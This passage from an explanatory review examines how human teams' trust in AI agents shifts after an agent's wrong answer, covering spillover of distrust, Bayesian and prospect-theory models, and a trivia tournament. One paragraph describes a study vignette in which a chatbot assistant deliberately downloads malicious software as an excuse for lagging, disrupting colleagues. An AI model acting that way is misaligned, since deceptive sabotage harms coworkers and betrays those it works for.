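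If her trust in Omar were only 0.3, her trust in the agent would fall to about 0.77. Omar's report would also have less effect if she already had more evidence about the agent. With α = 80 and β = 20, it would lower her trust in the agent only to 0.79, even if her trust in Omar were 0.9.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with the help of two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random. Afterwards, they rated that drone and sent the rating to their teammate, then rated the teammate and the drone the teammate had used.

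The model's typical (root-mean-square) error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored teammates' reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. This is evidence from real but very small teams that one person's experience with a machine affects another's trust in it.

However, the test favours the fuller model. It has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and Guo and colleagues fitted both to the same 16 ratings they used to measure the errors. The procedure also showed people a teammate's rating before asking for their own, which may have encouraged them to respond to it. In an ordinary discussion, a member might never say how much they trust an agent.

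A quiz team differs from these pairs because all its members see the same mistake. Omar's low rating partly reflects an error that Lena has already taken into account. If she treats his rating as new evidence, she lowers her trust twice for one wrong answer. Her higher rating would also pull Omar's up, so discussion might not lower the group's trust overall. It would tend to lower it if bad reports had more effect than good ones. The model allows for that, but Guo and colleagues do not report whether it happened.

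### What happens to the member who urged the AI's answer

If Ruth persuaded the others to accept Saturn, they may now trust her judgement less, which could lower the group's trust in the agent even if nobody changes their rating of it. If Ruth rates the agent at 0.9, the others rate it at 0.6, and her centrality is 0.4, the group's appraisal is 0.72. If her centrality falls to 0.2 and the others gain what she loses, the appraisal falls to 0.66. An analyst who looked only at changes in the ratings would miss this drop.

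The 2020 experiment does not show whether members lose influence in this way. Askarisichani and colleagues measured accuracy only from the answers members gave before the discussion. If Ruth had first chosen Jupiter and then argued for the agent's answer, the question would have counted in her favour. A loss of influence might also have appeared only slowly in the chips, because the survey asked about all past questions. But the platform saved every chat message, so researchers could identify who had argued for an agent's wrong answer and compare the chips that person received before and after.

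Two experiments on individuals give some idea of whom people blame when a human expert works with an AI. In the first, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser initially missed an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, by asking an AI to check the plan, or through an automatic warning from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

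After the adviser made a mistake, people trusted them less and were less willing to use them again. Trust in the AI did not change significantly, even though the AI had caught the mistake, and the effects on trust in the adviser and AI as a team were weak and inconsistent. Ratings of the adviser also varied more after a mistake, so an error may increase disagreement as well as lower average trust.

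In the second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine a technician scanning them for blood clots, with or without AI help. They analysed the results together with those from the advising experiment. When the technician or adviser made a mistake, people rated the human expert lower on all eight measures that the two experiments shared, while trust in the AI was comparatively unaffected. The mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the human and AI as a team.

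In both experiments, the human was wrong and the AI was right, so it was reasonable to trust the human less. The results do not show whom people would blame for following a wrong AI recommendation. The participants were also outside observers, who received the expert's help but had no say in whether to use AI. Ruth's teammates agreed to submit Saturn, so blaming her would mean admitting that they had been wrong to listen.

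How the AI's answer reaches the group may also affect the group's trust in it. In the quiz, everyone can see that the agent's answer was Saturn. If Ruth had consulted it privately and passed on the answer as her own recommendation, the others might have trusted her less and left their ratings of the agent unchanged.

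## Whether distrust spreads to the team's other AI agents

After agent A's wrong answer about Saturn, the quiz team can still consult three other agents. Members who distrust only agent A can switch to another, but if they distrust all four, they may ignore good advice from the three that did not make the mistake. Ye and colleagues wrote that an error may erode trust in the other agents too, but they did not report measuring this. Other researchers have tested for this spillover in experiments on individuals.

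### One faulty gauge among several

Automation researchers describe two ways people might respond when part of a system fails. With *component-specific trust*, a person loses trust only in the part that failed, while with *system-wide trust*, the person also loses trust in the parts that still work. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any effect on trust in the reliable parts as system-wide trust, even if trust in the faulty part falls much more.

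Early evidence supported the idea that people trust each component of an automated system separately. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed to carry out an action. People's trust in that subsystem could change while their trust in the other two stayed the same.

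Later experiments with aircraft instruments found the opposite. Keller and Rice compared the two theories in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). In the task, as described in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges for faults. Automated aids gave advice about the gauges, and participants could accept or ignore it. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it.

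With only two gauges, the bad aid was half of the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), but distrust still spread. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an eight-gauge experiment in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. People depended less on the perfect aids, and the effect was larger when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed real faults. This may be because false alarms are easier to notice. A wrong answer that a quiz team had adopted would also have been hard to miss.

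Since the other aids were perfect, any loss of trust in them made calibration worse. But participants had to learn from experience that these aids were perfect, and at the start they might reasonably have suspected that aids in the same cockpit were equally reliable.

### When one agent's error is evidence about the others

Suppose a team member thinks each agent is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, and so expects 75% accuracy from each. If agent A then gives a wrong answer, the accuracy the member should expect from agent B depends on how the member thinks the agents are related.

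If the accuracies of agents A and B are independent, A's error is no evidence about B's accuracy. A's expected accuracy falls to 66%, while B's stays at 75%.

Now suppose the member knows that the agents are equally accurate, either all 90% or all 60%. An error is four times as likely if the agents are 60% accurate (40% against 10%), so the probability that they are rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. Every agent's expected accuracy becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%. The member should therefore lower their trust in agents that the team has never consulted by as much as their trust in A.

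Most real cases fall between these extremes. The table shows what the member should expect after A's error if they are unsure whether the agents are equally accurate.

| Probability that all agents are equally accurate | Expected accuracy of A | Expected accuracy of each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 66% | 72% |
| 2/3 | 66% | 69% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |

The formula for a single agent generalizes to two. If the member starts with the same expected accuracy *m* and variance *v* for both agents, a wrong recommendation from A should lower trust in A by *v*/(1 − *m*) and trust in B by *c*/(1 − *m*), where *c* is the covariance between the two accuracies in the member's beliefs. The fall in B divided by the fall in A is *c*/*v*, the correlation between the accuracies. A member who lowers their rating of A by 12 points and their rating of B by 9 is acting as if the correlation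 were 0.75.

The same reasoning applies to successes. If all the agents are equally accurate, a right answer from A should raise the expected accuracy of every agent from 75% to 78%. Someone who trusts B less after A's mistakes but no more after A's successes is applying this reasoning inconsistently.

Spillover should also fade as the other agents build up their own records. Suppose the member initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A and B are equally accurate. A then gets 7 of 10 answers right, while B gets all 10 right. The different records are evidence that the agents differ in accuracy. The member should now expect B to be right 89.1% of the time, less than half a percentage point below the 89.5% they would expect if they had never seen A's answers.

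The best reason to expect two agents to be similarly accurate is that they run on the same underlying model. Having the same training data or looking up facts in the same database is also a good reason. Having the same maker is weaker evidence, because a company can sell both strong and weak products. A shared menu or a similar name is hardly evidence. The cause of the mistake matters too. If A was wrong because it used an outdated file that no other agent uses, the member has little reason to doubt B.

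Agents built on the same model may get the same questions wrong, so a team that wants a second opinion should prefer an agent built on a different model, if it is about as accurate.

### How much people carry over within one AI

People carry expectations from one task to another when they use a single AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If the first estimate directly affects the second, a 20-point drop during the grammar task would lower a person's starting estimate for travel planning by 6 to 8 points.

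Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would estimate the AI's accuracy afresh for each task. That seems too strict, because an AI that is bad at grammar may well be worse than average at other tasks. Carrying the estimate over was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had set a different accuracy for each task, which participants could not have known beforehand. Some of the relationship may also come from people who expect more of AI in general, since participants with a stronger tendency to trust automation started with higher estimates.

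*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a related experiment with trivia and mathematics questions, in which an AI gave confident wrong answers to one type of question. People's trust in its answers then differed between the two types, so they did not treat every answer from the AI alike. Some distrust may still have spread, because trust in the unaffected type could have fallen by a smaller amount.

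### Three causes that look alike

Team members' trust in agent B can fall after agent A's error even if they don't infer that the two agents are similar in quality. They may confuse the agents, for example by remembering that one of the AIs got the planet question wrong but not which one. Or the error may lead them to expect less of AI in general.

Any of the three causes could produce the same lower rating of B, but researchers could separate them by telling a team how its agents were built. Suppose the members learn that A and B run on one model and that C and D each run on a different one. After an error by A, the researchers ask the members to rate all four agents and an AI unrelated to the quiz.

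| Cause | Trust in B | Trust in C and D | Trust in an unrelated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about shared quality | Falls | Changes little | Changes little |
| Failure to tell the agents apart | Falls | Falls | Changes little |
| Changed view of AI | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If members confuse the agents, their trust in A should also fall too little, because they blame the other agents for some of its mistakes. Without this comparison, a researcher who sees trust fall in all four agents cannot tell whether the team needs clearer agent names, facts about how the agents were built, or a better understanding of how AI systems differ.

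### Giving each agent its own voice

Some experiments have tried to make the parts of a system easier to tell apart. In one by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), as described by Lopez and colleagues, people received feedback on each component's performance. They trusted the components to different degrees, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. The idea that people infer one component's quality from another's does not easily explain this, because each component's own record should soon have outweighed the others'. In another experiment, by Kluck and others (2018), people worked with four drones, and giving the drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes did not stop distrust from spreading.

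Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by moving sliders themselves or by leaving a room to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four assistants with different names and voices, one for each room. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room's automation failed 40% of the time, while the other rooms' automation stayed perfect. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

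| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

Trust in the three reliable rooms did not change significantly with four voices, but rose by about 20 points with one voice. Lopez and colleagues count this rise as system-wide trust because one room's failures coincided with changes in trust in the others, but distrust did not spread. The reliable rooms may have seemed better by contrast with the faulty one, and Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar effect.

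The paper also considers whether the students were simply learning that the other rooms worked. Trust in the perfect automation had started at only about 45, so a rise brought it closer to the automation's actual reliability. But learning alone does not explain why trust rose with one voice and not with four, since the reliable rooms worked equally well in both conditions. The number of voices had less effect on behaviour than on trust. Students used the living room's automation less and the other rooms' more, and the number of voices did not significantly affect this pattern.

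Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may need time and freedom to judge each component separately. Their students worked at their own pace on an easy task, while many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time limits, a difficult task or a second task. Experience may also help. Lee and Moray's participants used their system over several days, but most participants in this research have had only brief exposure. The quiz teams had just 15 seconds to choose an agent, so the time pressure they faced was closer to that in the gauge experiments, even though their agents were separate.

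### Judging all AI by one

People can also come to distrust systems they have never seen working. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the automation for the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens, from −3 to +3. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car, which in some cases had a faulty low-fuel warning light. They rated their trust in the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

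Average trust across the five devices was much lower after a failure. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust in the flight study and 33% in the car study, after setting aside variation from other sources. These averages include the device that failed, so they do not measure how much trust in the other four fell, but Rice and colleagues report that it did fall in both studies. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, used the same oxygen-mask scenario with European participants, whose trust in all the devices also clearly dropped.

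This reaction may be partly justified, because participants knew nothing else about the aircraft or car, and a failed device could be a sign of poor maintenance. Emotion also seems to matter. People who felt more negative when automation failed lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings explained 21% of the variation in loss of trust in the flight study and 18% in the car study. Age, gender, income and the other characteristics that Rice and colleagues considered did not help predict the loss of trust.

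*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) provides evidence about AI as a category, although its experiments concern morality rather than accuracy. In the first experiment, about 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it followed standard procedure. After reading about the sabotage, people expected more immoral and less moral behaviour from that assistant and from assistants of the same kind, and thought both deserved less moral concern. The effect on views of other assistants did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

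In the second experiment, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still worsened people's views of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct did not affect their views of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. A quiz team might likewise blame AI in general for answering "Saturn" without blaming people in general for a teammate's wrong answer. But sabotage is a much stronger sign of bad character than a wrong answer, and neither experiment measured how accurate people expected AIs to be.

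Two other sets of experiments tested failures of performance. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 earlier vignette experiments, with over 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure affected people's evaluations of other AIs more than a human's failure affected their evaluations of other humans. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found a similar difference in four experiments in different settings, apparently because people think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. That belief would explain why people expect the same AI to fail again, but to expect failure from a different AI, they must also assume that it has the same weakness.

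In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) used a survey-based experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly makes people avoid unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that after people had worked with several algorithms on tasks such as forecasting and categorising, one algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues' proposed explanation is *human-AI collective efficacy*, roughly a person's belief in how well people and AI can perform together. If they are right, telling a team that another agent is accurate might not be enough to restore its use, because members might still doubt their own ability to work with any AI.

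### When nobody knows which agent was wrong

The quiz team knew that agent A had given the wrong answer. When several agents contribute to one result, a team may have to work out which one made the error, and it could end up distrusting the wrong agent.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* studied this problem with 26 people, who each played six games of a naval battle alone. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. About once a minute, one AI agent recommended how many to use for defence and another recommended how many for attack. Each decision affected what was possible later. The game showed running and final scores, but players had to infer which earlier decisions had produced the result.

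Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones, but the changes often had little to do with what had gone wrong. They tended to blame one of the two agents for a failure and changed how they responded to that agent's advice. These conclusions are based mainly on how many aircraft players chose to send, so they are stronger evidence about reliance than about trust.

A player who trusted both agents equally and can't tell which one caused a loss should trust both less. Suppose a game is lost if either agent gives bad advice and won otherwise, each agent is expected to be right 75% of the time, and their accuracies and errors are independent. After a loss, the probability that the defence agent was wrong is 0.25/0.4375, or about 57%, and it is the same for the attack agent. There is a one-in-seven chance that both were wrong. If each agent was initially equally likely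 to be 90% or 60% accurate, the player should now expect about 71% accuracy from each. A player who blames only the defence agent, and so assumes the attack agent was right, would expect 66% from the defence agent and 78% from the attack agent.

When a player cannot tell which agent made a mistake, lower trust in both is not necessarily a sign of spillover. The mistake is evidence against each agent, even though neither agent's performance is evidence about the other. To measure spillover, researchers need a task in which people can see which agent made the mistake.

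### From one person's distrust to the team's

The pasteurisation and four-voice experiments show that distrust does not always spread. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* may provide another case, since it found no detectable change in trust in the AI after a human expert failed. But the researchers did not test whether the failure affected trust in the expert and trust in the AI differently, so the result does not establish that distrust stayed with the human.

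The spillover experiments above all measured individuals' responses, not the shared decision of a group with several AI agents. The trivia team muted one of its two agents after the "Willy Wonka" answer, but this does not show whether the players also trusted the other agent less.

Distrust of one agent could spread less to the others if a team member knows how the agents differ, and more if an influential member dismisses all of them. Suppose everyone in the team where Ruth's influence centrality is 0.4 and Tom's is 0.1 initially expects each agent to be right 75% of the time. After A's error, only Ruth assumes that all the agents are equally accurate, and she lowers her estimate of B to 66%. The group's appraisal of B falls by 0.4 × 9, or 3.6 points, to 71.4%. If only Tom had made this assumption, the group's appraisal would have fallen by 0.9 points.

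If Ruth convinces the others, the group's estimate of B's accuracy falls to 66%. A quiz team whose own best answer has a 50% chance of being right benefits from consulting an agent only if that agent is more than 70% accurate. The team would therefore still consult B if Ruth alone doubted it, but not if everyone adopted her view. Not consulting B could lose the team points, depending on whether Ruth was right about how the agents were related.

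## How the team's use of AI advice changes after the error

When quiz team members lower their ratings of agent A, they act differently only on questions where the lower rating changes their decision. On those questions, they may answer alone, ask another agent, or ask agent A but be more suspicious of its answer.

### Which questions an error affects

Under the quiz's scoring rules, asking an agent with accuracy *a* is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that the team's best answer is right, is below *a* − 0.2. A team that has never used agent A expects it to be right 75% of the time, so it should ask when its own best answer has less than a 55% chance of being right. After one wrong answer from A, the team expects it to be right 66.7% of the time, so the cut-off falls to about 47%.

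The error changes whether the team should ask the AI only when the team's best answer has between a 47% and a 55% chance of being right. A team that is 80% sure of its answer would not have asked even before the error, and a team that is guessing among the four options should still ask. If the team's confidence were spread evenly between 25% and 100%, it would ask on 40% of questions before the error and 29% after it.

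Even this drop may not occur if the team can ask another agent. If the members think the agents' accuracies are unrelated, they still expect 75% accuracy from agent B, and the cut-off for asking B is still 55%, so they should switch to B and consult as often as before. A fall in the team's total consultations, on questions of similar difficulty, would therefore suggest that distrust had spread to the other agents. An analyst could look for this in the quiz records without using the members' ratings.

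The cut-offs also assume that the team always adopts the agent's answer. Suppose the members have ruled out two of the four options and cannot choose between the other two. If the agent names an option they have ruled out, they can ignore it and guess. If the agent is right 66.7% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, asking it gives this team a 78% chance of being right. The team earns 1.9 points on average by asking and 1.5 by answering alone, so it should keep asking even though its own best answer has a 50% chance of being right.

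Whether a lower cut-off is a correction depends on the agent's real accuracy.

| Agent's real accuracy | Best cut-off | Effect of moving from 55% to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Closer to the best cut-off |
| 75% | 55% | Further away |
| 90% | 70% | Further away |

Moving the cut-off this way is an improvement if the agent's real accuracy is below about 71%. If agents' accuracies were spread evenly between 60% and 90%, about half of the agents that got their first answer wrong would be below that level. Even a team that followed Bayes' rule exactly would therefore move its cut-off in the wrong direction about half the time.

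### How attitudes to risk change the cut-offs

People do not always choose the option with the higher average score. According to *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people choosing between gambles judge outcomes as gains or losses, give losses more weight than gains, overreact to small probabilities and underreact to large ones. Ye and colleagues applied the theory to the quiz by treating each decision as a gamble. Answering alone wins 4 points or loses 1, while asking an agent wins 3 or loses 2.

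In their version, a gamble that wins *x* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses *y* points has the value

*w*(*p*) × *x*ᵅ − λ × *w*(1 − *p*) × *y*ᵝ.

- α and β measure sensitivity to the size of gains and losses. If they are below 1, each extra point counts for less than the one before.
- λ is the weight of losses relative to gains. If it is 2, losses count double.
- *w* distorts the probabilities. It is exp(−(ln(1/*p*))ᵞ), and γ can differ between gains and losses. If γ is 1, there is no distortion. If it is 0.7, a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 90% chance as about 81%.

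If every parameter is 1, the formula gives the average number of points. If losses count double and nothing else changes, answering alone is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and asking is worth 3*a* − 4(1 − *a*), or 7*a* − 4. The team should then ask when *p* is below (7*a* − 2)/6. This threshold is 54% before the error and 44% after it. The table compares this case with two others.

| How the team judges gambles | Cut-off before the error | Cut-off after the error |
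|---|---|---|
| Average points | 55% | 47% |
| Losses count double (λ = 2) | 54% | 44% |
| Extra points count for less (α = β = 0.8) | 59% | 50% |
| Distorted probabilities (γ = 0.7) | 51% | 41% |

The error lowers the cut-off by 8 to 10 percentage points in every row. Attitudes to risk barely change the effect of one error in these examples, but they do affect how often the team asks in general. A team that counts losses double, for instance, is less willing than others to ask an agent that it expects to be right less than 80% of the time, but more willing to ask one that it expects to be right more often than that.

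An error might also change the team's attitude to risk. A team that has just lost 2 points by adopting a wrong answer may weigh the next possible loss more heavily. Ye and colleagues estimated a single set of parameters for each team, so their models cannot show whether this happened.

### How well prospect theory predicted the teams' decisions

Ye and colleagues compared how well their Bayesian model and their influence model, each with and without prospect theory, predicted a team's first decision on each question. The team could submit any of four answers or ask any of four agents, so it had eight possible actions. Lower losses mean better predictions.

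| Model | Main loss | Binary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Influence | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Bayesian with prospect theory | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| Influence with prospect theory | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Random guessing | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Prospect theory cut the loss roughly in half on the main measure, and Ye and colleagues concluded that modelling risk is important. But its advantage is much smaller under binary loss, which depends only on the probability a model assigned to the action the team took. By that measure, the best model typically assigned the team's action a probability of about 33%, and the worst about 28%. The plain influence model and the Bayesian model with prospect theory did not differ significantly (p = 0.72).

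The main measure penalises confident mistakes less than binary loss does. On the main measure, a model that assigns all its probability to one action has a loss of zero if it is right and at most 2.08 if it is wrong, which is no worse than random guessing. Binary loss has no upper limit for the same mistake. The large advantage on the main measure may therefore come partly from prospect theory making the predictions more extreme.

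The models with prospect theory also had the advantage of being fitted to each team. Ye and colleagues chose the parameters using 30 of the team's questions and tested the models on the other 15. The plain models had nothing fitted to the individual team at this stage. A team that seldom asked for help in the first 30 questions probably seldom asked in the last 15, so a parameter that captured this habit would improve predictions even if the habit had nothing to do with risk. The paper does not report the fitted values, so it does not show whether the teams gave losses extra weight.

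The models are also poorly suited to detecting a general loss of trust. As the paper describes them, they divide each agent's expected accuracy by the total for all four agents. If all four are expected to be 75% accurate, each gets a 25% share. If only agent A falls to 66.7%, its share drops to 22.9% and the others rise to 25.7% each, so the models predict that the team will rely more on the others. But if distrust spreads and all four fall to 66.7%, each share is still 25%, and the models predict no change.

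### Why a team may never find out that it was wrong

In the quiz, a team learned about an agent only by asking it. A team that stops consulting agent A after one mistake gets no further evidence about it, so a low rating can last for the rest of the quiz. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot-stove effect*. People and organisations that learn from experience tend to repeat what has worked and drop what seems worse. They correct overestimates by continuing to use the option, but never correct underestimates of options they have dropped.

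This can happen even if the team keeps consulting the AI after an error. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed mathematically that using an option less often is enough. In his example, a learner observes two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more observations, and if it is negative, only one more. The learner's final average is then below zero 58.7% of the time, because ten more observations dilute a lucky start much more than one dilutes an unlucky start. The quiz cut-offs have a similar effect. A team that consults the agent on 29% of questions instead of 40% gets about 28% less evidence about it, just when the team needs that evidence to correct a rating that may be too low.

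The hot-stove effect can occur even when people interpret evidence without bias. Denrell found that learners who follow Bayes' rule are right on average across all the options they might meet, even when they sample less after a bad start. But when payoffs and initial beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up with an estimate below the initial average, balanced by a minority with higher estimates.

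In the quiz, giving up on an agent after a wrong answer is a bigger mistake when the agent is more accurate. Suppose each team stops asking an agent if its first answer is wrong, so the team's estimate of the agent's accuracy stays at 66.7%. If the agent is right 90% of the time, one team in ten will stop asking it, with an estimate about 23 points too low. If the agent is right 60% of the time, four teams in ten will stop, with an estimate about 7 points too high, but they will have been right to stop.

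A team gives up points when it tests an agent again. Suppose a team's best answer always has a 50% chance of being right, and its only agent has given one answer, which was wrong. Asking again earns 1.33 points on average, compared with 1.5 for answering alone. Asking is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 70% accurate, and the team would need two right answers to estimate its accuracy that high, since the first would raise the estimate to 68.8% and the second to 70.9%. If the team kept asking until the agent had given two right answers or a wrong one, and stopped using it after a wrong one, it would need more than ten further questions of this kind to come out ahead. A typical team consulted agents only about 12 times in the whole quiz, so giving up on one agent after an early error could be sensible.

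Giving up on all four agents is harder to justify. An untried agent with an expected accuracy of 75% is worth asking on the same question, because the team can gather evidence about it without losing points on average. But if spillover lowers the team's estimate of every agent to 66.7%, the team would answer such questions alone and learn nothing more about any of them.

Askarisichani and colleagues thought that the quiz teams explored the agents too little. They suggest that the reason may be a *pseudo-certainty effect*, a tendency to avoid risk when the expected outcome is positive and to seek it when trying to avoid a loss. Answering alone earned points on average whenever a team's best answer had more than a 20% chance of being right, so teams were nearly always choosing between options with positive expected outcomes. But the researchers do not say how much exploration would have been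 enough, or whether teams explored less after an error than before it, so teams could have been exploring too little from the first question.

Being in a group may reduce this caution. In separate experiments, Askarisichani and colleagues asked people to choose between gambles alone, then in a group before discussion, and again after discussion. In the group, people became less risk-averse and more sensitive to increases in gains and losses. Their choices also grew more alike in most groups. Estimates of risk aversion from individuals may therefore overstate how reluctant a team would be to try an agent again.

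A team could protect itself from the hot-stove effect by reacting more slowly to bad results, so that it doesn't abandon a good agent after an unlucky answer. But Denrell and March point out that slower learners are also more likely to persist with poor options. If agent A is a bad agent and its wrong answer was typical, a team that reacts slowly will keep using it.

### Dropping and keeping AI teammates in a trivia tournament

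In a tournament, Gor and colleagues observed what teams do when they keep getting new evidence about an agent. Nine teams competed in 24 matches, in person or online. Before a round or game, each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The teams knew the agents only by nickname and had no other information about them at first, but could watch them play.

Each match alternated between two kinds of question. On a *tossup*, a moderator read out clues, and any human or AI player could answer at any time. A right answer earned 10 points and a three-part *bonus* question. If a player answered wrong before the end of the question, the team lost 5 points and none of its players could answer again. On the bonus, the human players agreed on a first guess before they saw the AI agents' suggestions.

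Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering tossups. This resembles deciding not to consult an agent, because the team made the choice before seeing the agent's next answer. The players could still learn from a muted agent's suggestions on bonuses that they had judged it too harshly, but they could not unmute it until the next game.

Muting agents usually helped. Eight of the nine teams scored more points on tossups than the researchers estimate they would have without muting, and these eight captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and lost points that its agents would have earned. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent had not answered first.

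Teams often muted an agent at the wrong time. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best possible timing, which could be known only in hindsight. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, after tolerating several damaging errors. They muted too early in 18% of cases, by 9.8 questions on average, which is the closest thing to overcorrection in the tournament. Gor and colleagues also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average across all decisions. That figure doesn't fit the others, because the early decisions would move the average only 1.8 questions earlier, and the late ones would move it later.

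Teams at the in-person tournament also tended to choose AI teammates that earned more points (a rank correlation of 0.76). The correlation online was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents. The teams had seen many errors by then, but at least in person they could still tell the better agents from the worse ones.

### What the tournament's two error rates count

On bonus questions, the AI suggestions raised the players' accuracy from 42.8% for their first guess to 81.7% for their final answer. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues found under-reliance in 3.9% of the 998 cases where the first guess was wrong and an agent's output contained the right answer, and over-reliance in 1.7% of the 666 cases where the first guess was right.

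The researchers conclude that teams were somewhat too cautious about AI advice. But the two rates depend heavily on how often an agent agreed with the team's first guess.

| Mistake | At least one agent agreed with the first guess | No agent agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 64.5% of 31 cases | 2.0% of 967 cases |
| Over-reliance | 0.5% of 604 cases | 12.9% of 62 cases |

In 31 cases, one agent confirmed a team's wrong guess while the other had the right answer. Teams kept the wrong guess in about 20 of these cases, which made up about half of the 39 instances of under-reliance. They kept it in 81% of the 21 cases where players were already confident, compared with 30% of the 10 cases where they were unsure. Gor and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

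When no agent agreed with their guess, teams gave up a right guess more often than they kept a wrong one. They seem to have been more dependent on AI's support than cautious about AI in general. The overall over-reliance rate is low largely because at least one agent agreed with most of the right guesses. The rate also seems to include cases where both agents were right, so the team had no wrong suggestion to follow.

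The counts need some caution because 998 and 666 add up to more than the 1,440 bonus responses that the researchers report. A first guess is either right or wrong, so the two groups should not overlap, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

An agent's past errors seem to have mattered less on bonuses than on tossups. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. In the 307 revisions where players had not just followed an answer that both agents shared, they relied on their own knowledge 75.2% of the time and on an agent's reputation 4.2% of the time. By contrast, an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting. A wrong answer may therefore discourage a team from asking an agent more than it discourages the team from accepting an answer it can check for itself.

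### Whether the teams improved with practice

Gor and colleagues report that "inaccuracies" on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% as the tournament went on, but they do not define the term. It cannot mean under-reliance or over-reliance as they define them, because the overall rates of both are far lower. It is also unlikely to mean the share of wrong final answers. That share was 18.3% over the whole tournament, and it should have been higher if it fell from 28% to 18%, unless most of the questions came near the end.

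A clearer measure is how often teams chose the right agent when the two disagreed and one was right. This rose from 27.1% at first to 75.0% later. Picking at random would have kept it near 50%, so the teams seem to have learned which answers to believe. They also became more likely to adopt a right answer when one was available, especially on the hardest questions.

This is evidence that groups can get better at using AI advice while still seeing its mistakes, but it does not show how they reacted to any one mistake. Some of the improvement may have come from better agents or more suitable questions, because teams changed their AI teammates during the tournament and the rounds had different themes. The researchers have released their data, so others could compare each team's decisions just before and just after an agent's error.

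### Comparing decisions before and after an apparent mistake

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") compares how individuals, rather than teams, use AI advice before and after an apparent error. Participants judged a series of images and could revise their belief about each one after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers looked for recommendations that participants probably saw as obvious mistakes. In these cases, a participant who was nearly certain received a contrary recommendation and barely changed their belief, despite having followed the AI at least a little on an earlier task.

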